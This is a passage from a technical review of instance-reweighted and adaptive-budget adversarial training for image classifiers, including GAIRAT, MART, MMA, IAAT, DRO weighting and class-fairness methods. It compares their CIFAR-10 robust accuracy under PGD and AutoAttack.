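With α = 2, lowering c from 0.38 to 0.33 raises this from 20.4% to 23.9%, about as much as the weights achieved on CIFAR-10. Yet the network makes exactly the same errors, because dividing all its logits by a constant can shrink the margins this way without moving any decision boundary.

Zeng and colleagues also plot the normalised weights over the test set. The weights bunch together more as the training α rises, which they interpret as the attacker failing to find especially vulnerable examples. A general loss of confidence would produce the same plots. Reporting the accuracy of both networks under a common set of weights would help separate the two explanations.

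The choice of α is another weakness. As α grows, importance-sampled accuracy tends to zero for any network that misclassifies even one attacked test example, because the weight concentrates on the example with the lowest margin. Suppose a network classifies 9,999 of 10,000 attacked test examples correctly, each with a margin of 0.9, and misclassifies one with a margin of −0.5. It scores 99.99% at α = 0, which is its ordinary robust accuracy, but 50% at α = 6.6, where the single failure has half the total weight. Intermediate values of α give every score in between, and nothing about real attackers justifies choosing 1 or 2 in particular.

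The result also depends on the attack. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss in PGD-20 with a margin loss, which measures the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. They use a test α of 1.

| Attack | Training | Uniform (%) | Importance-sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | TRADES | 53.38 | 33.36 |
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | TRADES, weighted | 54.10 | 36.36 |
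| PGD-20, margin loss | TRADES | 49.50 | 25.64 |
| PGD-20, margin loss | TRADES, weighted | 48.95 | 25.70 |

The three-point gain disappears, and the weights lower uniform accuracy by half a point. An attacker that can choose its targets can presumably choose its loss function too, so this comparison is more relevant. With plain PGD training, the weights still give a gain of about one point under the changed attack.

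### Weights as a worst case

Zeng and colleagues assume a formula for the attacker's preferences, whereas distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) derives one by training against the worst population within a set distance of the observed data. This makes the attacker's choice of targets part of the optimisation. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) apply DRO to adversarial training in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*.

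Let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the loss on example i after the attack. The attacker picks weights w<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1 in order to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i-\tau\sum_i w_i\log(n\,w_i)$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights, and τ is the price the attacker pays for departing from them. Setting the derivative with respect to w<sub>i</sub> to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint on the total, gives

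$$\ell_i-\tau\log(n\,w_i)-\tau-\lambda=0$$

and therefore

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

So the worst-case weights are exponential in the loss. Substituting them back leaves the trainer with a single function to minimise:

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)$$

When τ is very large this is the plain average, and as τ approaches zero it becomes the largest single loss. The three attacked points of the linear example show the transition:

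| Point | Loss under attack | Weight, τ → ∞ | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Near-boundary | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Misclassified | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

At τ = 1 the near-boundary point has almost exactly the weight it would have without distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and at τ = 0.25 it has less. DRO gives more weight to examples with high losses, and the highest losses come from examples far on the wrong side of the boundary. DRO is therefore a principled reason for unequal weights, but no particular reason to give more weight to examples near the boundary.

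Zeng and colleagues' formula is the special case in which the attacker's loss is the negative margin and τ is 1/α. Their test therefore corresponds exactly to an attacker who minimizes the average margin, with a penalty of 1/α for each unit of divergence from uniform choice. Their training does not quite match this attacker, because it multiplies the cross-entropy by weights that are worst-case for the negative margin. One benefit of this mismatch is that margin weights have a ceiling, so a few mislabelled images cannot dominate them to the same extent as they can worst-case weights for cross-entropy. Those weights are proportional to p<sup>−1/τ</sup>, where p is the probability of the true class, so at τ = 1 an example at p = 0.001 gets 500 times the weight of one at 0.5.

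The exponential form comes from the choice of divergence. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) derives weights for a broader class of divergences, and the attacker again shifts weight towards examples with larger losses. Zeng and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks against weights that maximise the loss under a limit on the sum of squared departures from equal weights. The network trained with α = 2 had a lower weighted loss than the baseline at every limit they tried. This test is fairer than the exponential one because the weights come from a different family. But lower confidence would also help here, since it reduces the cross-entropy of confidently wrong predictions.

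Zeng and colleagues preferred their own formula partly because exact DRO weights require the loss on every training example before each update. Sow and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running average of the exponentials from one batch to the next. On CIFAR-10, the version of their method that scored best under AutoAttack raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.29% to 57.65% overall and from 28.35% to 40.13% on the weakest 30% of classes. Under AutoAttack, however, overall accuracy rose only from 45.22% to 45.58%, and two other versions scored below equal weights. Sow and colleagues report results for the weakest classes only under PGD. Because the overall gain nearly disappeared under AutoAttack, the gain on the weakest classes needs to be tested against it too.

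In the same comparison, the method of Zeng and colleagues beat equal weights on the weakest classes under PGD-20, with 31.24%, but fell to 40.9% overall under AutoAttack. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) similarly found that earlier weighting schemes failed against stronger attacks, both with and without access to the network's gradients. It instead based the weight on the vulnerability of the clean example from which the attack starts.

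### Which attackers can choose?

Some attackers choose their inputs. A spammer with a thousand candidate images needs only one that gets past the filter. Other attackers have to work with a given input, such as a particular stop sign they want misread or a particular face they want accepted. Robust accuracy that counts all inputs equally describes this second kind of attacker reasonably well if the inputs they target are typical.

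The spammer fits importance sampling less well than it first seems. An attacker who knew the network fully and could choose any test image would always pick one on which the attack was sure to succeed. This is the limit of large α, where all imperfect networks score zero. A moderate α describes an attacker who prefers weak targets but often strikes strong ones. An attacker could behave this way because it has a limited supply of inputs or because it has limited knowledge of the network, since computing margins requires access to the network or at least to its output probabilities. But then the weights should reflect how much the attacker knows and which inputs are available, and the margin alone determines neither.

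An attacker who can choose any image may not need to perturb it. Zeng and colleagues' TRADES network has a clean accuracy of 82.93% on CIFAR-10, so it misclassifies about 17% of test images even without an attack. These images tend to have very low margins under attack, so they receive some of the largest weights. Importance-sampled accuracy therefore reflects ordinary accuracy as well as robustness, and a defender worried about attackers who choose their targets has as much reason to work on clean errors as on near-boundary examples.

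Choosing a class is easier than choosing an individual image, because the attacker only has to know a class the classifier is bad at, such as cats, and doesn't need margins. Sow and colleagues point out that a network with an average robust accuracy of 49% may have only 14% on its weakest class, so an attacker who targets that class succeeds about 86% of the time instead of about half. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming the Long Tail* that an attacker can also target a rare class, however seldom it occurs in the data. Their defence gives rare classes larger perturbations in training and does not change the loss weights.

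### Weak classes behind the average

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but robustness varies widely between classes. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* that a network had 71.9% robust accuracy on ships and 21.2% on cats under PGD-20. They attribute the gap to similarity between classes, since the network confuses cats with dogs, birds, deer and frogs far more often than with vehicles.

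The pattern recurs across training methods. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 22 published robust networks by a lower bound on the change needed to alter their predictions. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs in the other four. Two of the five networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had a class whose score rounded to 0.000.

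Shah and colleagues also find that networks with higher average scores tend to have wider gaps between their best and worst classes, which they describe as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their figures allow a more favorable reading, because the weak classes of the better networks are still more robust than those of the worse networks. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest average score (0.526) also has the highest score on its weakest class (0.335) and the lowest inequality when gaps are measured relative to the average.

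Worst-class accuracy avoids the main faults of importance sampling. The classes are fixed before training, so the network's confidence does not affect how much each example counts. It has no α to choose, and a single error does not bring the score to zero. It is also the natural measure for an attacker who can pick a class but not an image.

Zhi and colleagues apply DRO at this level in a method called CODAT. The attacker sets one weight per class, under a limit η on the chi-squared divergence from equal weights, and the worst case has a closed form:

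$$p_k=\frac1K\Big(1+\sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

K is the number of classes and R<sub>k</sub> the average adversarial loss on class k, while R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these losses across classes. With η = 0.25, a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets 1.5 times the usual weight. These weights rise in a straight line with the loss, not exponentially. The trainer ends up minimising R̄ + √η σ, the usual average plus a penalty on differences between classes. (The formula holds as long as no weight comes out negative.)

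*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights equal and changes the labels. Its method, ABSLD, trains a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a larger robust one, and makes those probabilities sharper for classes on which the small network performs badly. A sharper label acts much like a larger weight. If the small network gives the true class probability p and the target is q, the pull on that class's logit is q − p, instead of the 1 − p that a hard label would give. At p = 0.6, a target of 0.95 gives a pull of 0.35, while a target of 0.65 gives only 0.05.

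In a preliminary experiment without imitation, Zhao and colleagues used those two targets, one for hard classes and one for easy classes, instead of 0.8 for every class. Under PGD, robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average barely changed.

The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. WAT is an earlier method that concentrates on the worst class, and RSLAD trains by imitation without adjusting for class.

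| Study | Training | Average (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | Equal weights | 47.01 | 18.80 |
| Zhi and colleagues | TRADES | 49.52 | 24.50 |
| Zhi and colleagues | WAT | 46.80 | 30.90 |
| Zhi and colleagues | CODAT | 46.57 | 32.30 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Equal weights | 46.44 | 16.80 |
| Zhao and colleagues | TRADES | 48.17 | 25.90 |
| Zhao and colleagues | WAT | 45.97 | 29.50 |
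| Zhao and colleagues | RSLAD | 51.25 | 25.50 |
| Zhao and colleagues | ABSLD | 50.25 | 31.00 |

These gains remain under AutoAttack, unlike most of the gains in this section from weighting individual examples. Compared with equal weights, CODAT adds 13.5 points on the worst class and loses 0.4 on average. If the same class is weakest in both networks, the other nine lose an average of about two points. CODAT is therefore better than equal weights against an attacker who picks the class, though slightly worse against one who does not.

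The ranking among the class-level methods is less certain. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so a 30% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is as large as the difference between CODAT and WAT. TRADES, which uses no class weights, is also a strong baseline, with higher worst-class accuracy than plain equal-weight training and higher average accuracy than CODAT.

On CIFAR-100, every method that Zhi and colleagues tested has a worst-class accuracy of 1% or 2% under AutoAttack. Each class has 100 test images, so the methods differ by at most one image. In training without attacks, *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) found that reweighting often lowered accuracy on hard classes, so giving a class extra weight does not guarantee better accuracy on it.

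Class weights treat every example in a class alike, however close it is to the decision boundary. Their success supports the idea that a defender should prepare for an attacker who chooses its targets, but it is not evidence that examples with small margins should get more weight than others in the same class.

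## The case from limited model capacity

A second argument for unequal weights is that a network cannot fit every attacked example, so training should use the network's limited capacity for the examples that shape the decision boundary. Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent, which grows with its number of parameters. This argument does not depend on how the attacker picks targets. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* makes this argument and bases a weighting method, GAIRAT, on it.

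### Why robustness takes capacity

Mądry and colleagues gave an early version of the argument. A straight line that separates the points of two classes may still cut through some of the squares of inputs an attacker can reach from those points. A boundary that avoids all the squares may have to bend much more. To test this on MNIST, they started with a tiny convolutional network and kept doubling its size. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked examples fell.

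"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" adds that adversarial training has to smooth the network's output over the whole neighbourhood of each example. It gives the neighbourhood's volume as (1 + ε)<sup>d</sup> for d input dimensions, or about 10<sup>41</sup> for CIFAR-10. But volume is a poor measure of the capacity required. A linear classifier classifies a point's entire neighbourhood correctly if a single inequality holds, regardless of the number of dimensions. A network uses capacity to bend its decision boundary around neighbourhoods that lie close to another class. This supports the idea that examples near the boundary need more capacity, but it also suggests that those far from it use little, so giving them less weight would free little.

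### Can large networks fit attacked data?

The main evidence that models lack capacity for adversarial training is their training error. "Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training", the paper that introduced GAIRAT, reports experiments in which networks of several sizes were trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using PGD-10. In ordinary training, a ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers) fits the clean images completely. In adversarial training, neither it nor the larger networks reached zero error on attacked training images, and adding many more parameters reduced that error only by a small constant factor. When the perturbation budget for the ResNet-18 was raised from 1/255 to 16/255, the error rose sharply, and at 16/255 zero error was hard to reach even on clean training images.

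These experiments show what networks achieve in 100 epochs, not what they can represent. According to the paper itself, long enough training could bring the error close to zero. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget. Both plain PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set under PGD-10. TRADES did so even when random labels replaced the true ones. Plain PGD training failed on random labels at first, but it succeeded when Dong and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial one. The network therefore had enough capacity to fit even random labels, and plain PGD training had failed because of the optimisation.

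Smaller networks do seem less able to fit adversarial training examples. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports robust training accuracy on CIFAR-100 of 85% for a ResNet-18 and 99% for a WRN-28-10. But the wider network's robust test accuracy was only 24%, against 22% for the smaller one, so nearly all the extra capacity went into fitting the training set.

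Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had seen the same gap on CIFAR-10, where a wide residual network fitted the attacked training set fully but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. They suspect a shortage of data. For two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, they prove that a single example can be enough to learn a good ordinary classifier, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d for a fixed perturbation budget. The bound applies to every learning algorithm, so no choice of weights could remove the need for more examples in that setting.

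Theory also suggests that capacity need not be the obstacle. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that sufficiently large networks exist with arbitrarily small adversarial training error and good robust accuracy on new data, provided the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation budget meet certain conditions. The required size depends on how smooth the target function is. The proof does not show that training finds these networks.

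Even if a model's capacity is too limited to protect every example, that does not determine which ones it should prioritize. If the aim is to classify as many examples as possible correctly under attack, the best candidates are those that a small change in the boundary would protect. Some examples near the boundary qualify, but a badly misclassified image probably does not, and protecting it could leave several others vulnerable. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* mentions that one might discard misclassified examples far from the boundary as outliers, but its method keeps them at full weight.

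### From attack steps to weights

GAIRAT estimates an example's distance to the boundary by counting how many steps PGD needs to flip it. The count is called κ. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Start from each clean image with κ = 0 and run K steps of PGD, usually ten. Before each step, add 1 to κ if the network still classifies the current image correctly.
2. Convert κ into a weight with a decreasing function.
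3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
4. Update the network on the weighted sum of the losses at the final attacked images.

An image that the network gets wrong without any attack has κ = 0. With ten steps, an image has κ = 10 if the network is still right after nine of them. Adversarial training runs PGD anyway, so κ costs almost nothing extra, although it is only a coarse substitute for distance. The preferred weight function is

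$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where λ shifts the point at which the weight drops. As λ grows without limit, all weights become equal. The table gives the weights before normalisation for K = 10, along with those from a linear function, 1 − κ/(K + 1), that the designers also tried.

| κ | Tanh, λ = 0 | Tanh, λ = −1 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
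| 3 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 | 0.09 |

GAIRAT's tanh function is close to an on-off switch. At λ = 0 the largest weight is about 22,000 times the smallest, whereas Zeng and colleagues' weights differ by a factor of at most 55 at α = 2. Take a batch of 128 images in which 40 have κ of 3 or less and the other 88 have κ = 10. After normalisation, each of the 40 has about 1/40 of the total weight instead of 1/128, and the 88 safe images together have about 0.01%, so GAIRAT in effect drops them from the batch. Because the weights are normalised within each batch, an image's weight also depends on the other images in its batch. If only five were vulnerable, each of those five would get about a fifth of the total.

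The designers compared the tanh function with the linear one and with a sigmoid, and the tanh version had the highest robust accuracy under PGD-20. Since (1 + tanh u)/2 equals 1/(1 + e<sup>−2u</sup>), their tanh function is their sigmoid made twice as steep. Steeper weights therefore did better in this comparison, at least against this attack. Lowering λ likewise raised PGD-20 accuracy and reduced clean accuracy further.

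Training began with a period of equal weights, called burn-in. It lasted 60 of 120 epochs for the wide networks in the results below, and 75 of 100 epochs when the designers combined their weights with TRADES. In both cases it ended when the learning rate first dropped. A longer burn-in reduced both the gain in robust accuracy and the loss in clean accuracy.

### The blocking effect

Cross-entropy already gives more influence to examples with low margins, so GAIRAT's additional weights need a justification. Its designers accept that the loss does this in ordinary training, and compare it to the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it and any that are misclassified. They argue that in adversarial training the network learns from the inputs that maximise its loss, and so learns to prevent large losses. The losses then differ less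 between important and unimportant examples, which they call the blocking effect.

The same reasoning distinguishes GAIRAT from older methods that focus on hard examples. AdaBoost trains a series of classifiers and raises the weight of examples that earlier ones misclassified. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>, where p is the probability of the true class and γ is a positive constant, so that confident correct predictions count for less. Both methods measure difficulty from the classifier's output on the example. GAIRAT instead uses κ, which measures how long the example stayed correctly classified during the attack. The final loss might not reflect this.

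The blocking effect is plausible, but the designers argue for it without measuring it, and it fits poorly with their own capacity experiments. If a network still misclassifies many attacked training images, each has a loss above 0.69 because its true class has a probability below one half. An image that is still classified correctly after the attack, with a probability of 0.95, has a loss of 0.05. The loss therefore still separates the two groups clearly. κ could add information within each group, for example by distinguishing an image that is misclassified after one attack step from one that takes nine. Showing that this information matters would require comparing κ with equally steep weights based on the loss.

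### Safe examples and robust overfitting

GAIRAT's designers also use κ to explain robust overfitting. They tracked it for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images while training a ResNet-18 with equal weights. The number of safe images rose throughout training and jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate first dropped. From then on, they argue, most of each batch consists of attacked images that the network already classifies correctly. In their account, these images reinforce what the network has learnt and outweigh the few it still gets wrong, so robust test error starts to rise. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input also grew abruptly at each drop in the learning rate. They took this as a sign that the boundary was becoming more contorted around the attacked images.

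Applying the weights from epoch 31 onwards gave lower robust test error under PGD-20 than equal weights did. An experiment with friendly adversarial training (FAT) also supports the explanation. FAT stops each attack at or shortly after the first misclassification, so robustness and the number of safe images both grow more slowly. When the attack stopped very soon after succeeding, FAT showed no robust overfitting, and adding GAIRAT's weights brought no benefit.

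Dong and colleagues' wide networks ended up classifying almost all attacked training images correctly, so they must have learnt the vulnerable ones too. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that safe images drown out vulnerable ones, since the network should then stop improving on the vulnerable ones. Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to this close fit, because it requires confident predictions on attacked images that lie close to another class. GAIRAT's results are compatible with this view. Its robust error on the training set was higher than with equal weights, so it may help partly by fitting the training set less closely. A shortage of capacity does not seem to be the cause of the overfitting either, since a small convolutional network in the same study overfitted less than the ResNet-18.

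### The original results

The main comparison in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* uses WRN-32-10 networks on CIFAR-10, with λ = 0 and a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The figures are medians over five runs. PGD+ runs 40 steps from each of five random starting points. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy on the test set, and "last" is the final checkpoint. The TRADES rows use the slightly deeper WRN-34-10 and λ = −1.

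| Training | Checkpoint | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Best | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| GAIRAT | Best | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| Equal weights | Last | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT | Last | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| TRADES | Best | 84.88 | 56.43 | 54.33 |
| TRADES with GAIRAT weights | Best | 86.99 | 63.32 | 56.77 |
| TRADES | Last | 85.66 | 53.31 | 50.11 |
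| TRADES with GAIRAT weights | Last | 86.86 | 60.65 | 52.70 |

When each method is evaluated at its best checkpoint, GAIRAT is 5.85 points more accurate than equal-weight training under PGD-20 and 1.17 points less accurate on clean data. The standard deviations are around half a point or less, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain these differences. Early stopping is also unlikely to explain them, because both methods benefit from it.

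However, all of these robust accuracies were measured with PGD, and even a stronger version of PGD shrinks the gains. At the best checkpoint, moving from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowers accuracy by 0.7 points with equal weights and by 2.2 with GAIRAT. For TRADES, the gain from the weights falls from 6.9 points to 2.4. The evidence that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting also weakens. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-20 falls by 5.2 points with equal weights and 4.1 with GAIRAT, but under PGD+ it falls by 5.2 and 5.3. Under PGD+, then, GAIRAT raises accuracy at both checkpoints but doesn't reduce the decline, and a network trained with equal weights and stopped early (51.28%) beats GAIRAT at the end of training (50.32%).

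In an appendix to the paper, ResNet-18 networks trained with and without the weights both drop to around 40% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between class scores. Kanai and colleagues describe weighted methods in general as vulnerable to AutoAttack.

### MART, an earlier scheme

Wang and colleagues proposed a different kind of weighting, called MART, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, a year before GAIRAT appeared there. MART came out of experiments on the 13% of CIFAR-10 training images that their first network misclassified. Attacking those images with a single gradient step instead of PGD-10 barely changed the final robust accuracy. Adding a penalty to their loss for predictions that change under attack raised it significantly, and by more than adding the same penalty for an equal number of correctly classified images.

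Their reasoning starts from counting errors. For an image that the network classifies correctly when clean, "the prediction changes under attack" and "the attacked prediction is wrong" are the same event, so a separate penalty for change adds nothing. For a misclassified image the two can differ, and MART therefore applies the penalty there. Since a count of errors has no useful gradient, MART replaces each part with a smooth function. Its loss on a clean image x with attacked version x̂ is

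$$-\log p_y(\hat x)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat x)\Big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class, and Wang and colleagues justify it with a version of the capacity argument, saying that adversarial examples require a stronger classifier. The third is the consistency penalty from TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability the network assigns to the true class of the clean image. This factor is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 0.7 when it is 0.3. The constant β, set to 5 or 6, is the same for all images.

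MART's weights apply only to the consistency penalty and leave the adversarial cross-entropy equally weighted. They also depend on the model's confidence on the clean image, which may be high even when a small change to the image would flip the prediction. With a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, MART's best checkpoint reached 58.56% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 52.68% for standard adversarial training, while clean accuracy fell from 87.30% to 84.17%. The weights can account for only part of this gain. In tests on a ResNet-18, removing the factor 1 − p<sub>y</sub>(x) clearly lowered robust accuracy, but so did dropping the second term of the loss.

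GAIRAT's designers later tried their weights, ω, in MART. Replacing MART's factor on the consistency penalty with ω made little difference. Applying ω to the cross-entropy term instead raised robust accuracy under PGD-20, the attack against which GAIRAT itself does best.

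## The case for gentler treatment near the boundary

"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" (GAIRAT) argues that training should concentrate on examples near the decision boundary because they are hard to protect. Other researchers agree that they are hard to protect but conclude that the perturbation budget is too large for them. They would weaken the attack on these examples and keep each example's weight at 1/n.

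Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, use two CIFAR-10 images to illustrate why a single perturbation budget is too large for some images and too small for others. The first, a bird, has images within 8/255 of it that look like deer. A classifier that labels everything in that range "bird" will misclassify those deer if they appear at test time. The second, a deer, is far from any other class and could withstand perturbations much larger than 8/255, but ordinary adversarial training never uses them.

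Larger uniform budgets reduce clean accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 67.7%.

### Is the full budget impossible for some examples?

Balaji and colleagues call the demands of adversarial training "infeasible". If two images of different classes lie less than 16/255 apart, some inputs are within 8/255 of both, and no classifier can give those inputs both labels. This conflict arises only if such pairs exist. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) proves that if two classes lie a distance d apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example withstands every attack of size d/2 on the training set. The theorem uses Euclidean distance, but by the triangle inequality it also holds for attacks that cap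 the change to each pixel, if the classifier measures distance by the largest pixel difference.

CIFAR-10's training images seem far enough apart. Dong and colleagues' wide network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on them under PGD-10 at the usual budget, which would be impossible if many neighbourhoods overlapped. "Infeasible" is therefore too strong for the training set. The bird example concerns deer that are absent from the training set, and the argument there is that a network can protect the bird fully but make errors on new images as a result. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives theoretical support for this kind of tradeoff. It proves that in the worst case some loss from attacks is unavoidable even when the data distribution is known, and that reducing vulnerability near the boundary can lower ordinary accuracy.

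An example may also lie close to the network's current boundary only because the boundary is in the wrong place, in which case training should move it. It would help to know whether the attacked image still shows its original class, but there is no known formula for that. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) approximates an answer with a second network, which learns to weaken the perturbation pixel by pixel so that the image still shows its true class. The methods below mostly rely on the classifier's own boundary and differ in how they let it move.

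### MMA: attacking at the current distance

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, tries to increase each example's distance to the boundary directly. With d for that distance, S⁺ for the correctly classified examples and S⁻ for the rest, Ding and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d(x_i,y_i)\}+\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}L(\theta,x_j,y_j)$$

The constant d<sub>max</sub> is the distance beyond which an example needs no more protection, and β sets the relative weight of the two sums. Misclassified examples contribute only their clean loss.

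The obstacle is that d is itself the solution of a minimisation, so its gradient is not obvious. A one-dimensional case shows the way round. Let M(δ, θ) be the highest other logit minus the true one after a change of size δ. M is zero at the boundary, so M(d, θ) = 0. Differentiating with respect to a single parameter θ gives

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial\theta}=-\,\frac{\partial M/\partial\theta}{\partial M/\partial\delta}\quad\text{at }\delta=d$$

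The denominator is positive because M rises as the input crosses the boundary. A parameter change that lowers the loss at the boundary point therefore increases the distance. Ding and colleagues prove that this also holds in many dimensions, where a small enough gradient step on the loss at the shortest successful perturbation lengthens that perturbation. For ReLU networks, which are not smooth, they prove only that some direction in parameter space both lowers the loss there and increases the distance.

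Lowering the loss at a fixed budget gives no such guarantee. Suppose that M = 0.4(δ − 3) before an update, with δ in units of 1/255, and M = 0.25(δ − 2) after it. At the full budget of 8, the loss has fallen from 2 to 1.5, but the boundary has moved from 3 to 2, so the example is easier to attack. The distance at which the loss reaches 2 has grown from 8 to 10, but that distance is only an upper bound on d. When the budget is smaller than d, fixed-budget training increases a lower bound instead, which is more useful.

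MMA runs PGD on each correctly classified example, then searches along the direction PGD found for the point where the prediction is about to change. If that point is closer than d<sub>max</sub>, MMA uses it as the adversarial example. The loss weights it by 2/3 and the clean version by 1/3. Ding and colleagues added the clean term because without it the loss became so flat around each input that PGD was worse at finding the boundary.

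This procedure also changes how much cross-entropy emphasizes each example. The search stops where the true class's exponentiated logit equals the sum of the other classes' exponentiated logits, so the true class has a probability of one half. Every attacked example therefore has the same cross-entropy, 0.69, and the same gradient magnitude, 0.5, with respect to its true logit, whether its distance to the boundary is 1/255 or 10/255. MMA gives the examples it attacks more equal influence than equal-weight training does.

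To test the theory, Ding and colleagues tracked 500 training images under a Euclidean budget. At the end of training, 37.8% of them had a distance to the decision boundary below 0.05 with ordinary PGD training, compared with 20.4% with MMA. Misclassified images count as distance zero, so part of this gap may reflect MMA's better clean accuracy. The failure of large fixed budgets also fits the theory. Training at 24/255 from the start left a CIFAR-10 network at 10.9% clean accuracy, close to guessing, while raising the budget gradually to 24/255 over 50 epochs gave 58.4%.

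Increasing one example's distance from the decision boundary may still reduce another's. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, and their method, DyART, prioritises the smallest distances. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) explains that DyART does this with a loss that decays exponentially with distance. DyART takes its gradient from the same line of work as MMA, but has gone back to favouring near-boundary examples.

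### IAAT: a stored radius for each image

Instance-adaptive adversarial training, or IAAT, is the method that Balaji and colleagues built on their argument. It stores a radius for every training image and updates it once per epoch:

1. Run PGD at the stored radius plus γ. If the prediction stays correct, propose this larger radius.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at the stored radius, and propose keeping it if the prediction stays correct.
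3. If that attack succeeds too, propose the stored radius minus γ.
4. Set the new radius to 0.9 times the stored one plus 0.1 times the proposal.

On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9/255, so a radius changes by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. As in MMA, if the network misclassifies a clean image, it trains on that image unperturbed.

An untrained network gets most images wrong, which would shrink all the radii at once, so training starts with a warm-up of 5 or 10 epochs that uses a radius of 8/255 for every image. With a ResNet-18, leaving out the warm-up raised clean accuracy from 87.26% to 89.62% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD-1000 from 41.16% to 38.08%.

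The average radius in IAAT settles at about 11/255, above the usual budget. IAAT uses smaller radii than usual only for images near the boundary, and considerably larger ones for many others. The images with small radii often look ambiguous to people, and attacks of 16/255 visibly turn some of them into another class. This suggests that the radii partly reflect the images themselves, though the evidence is a selection of pictures, with no systematic count.

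### Friendly adversarial training: stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses what happens during the attack rather than a stored radius. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, observe that PGD continues after flipping a prediction and may move the input far into the other class's region. Training then has to separate classes whose inputs are mixed together, a problem they call cross-over mixture. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of an inner layer. The classes were separate on clean images, badly mixed under PGD-20, and much less mixed when the attack stopped at its first success.

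FAT therefore replaces the worst adversarial example with the mildest one that still fools the network by a margin ρ:

$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'}\;L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{such that}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_k L(\theta,x',k)\ge\rho$$

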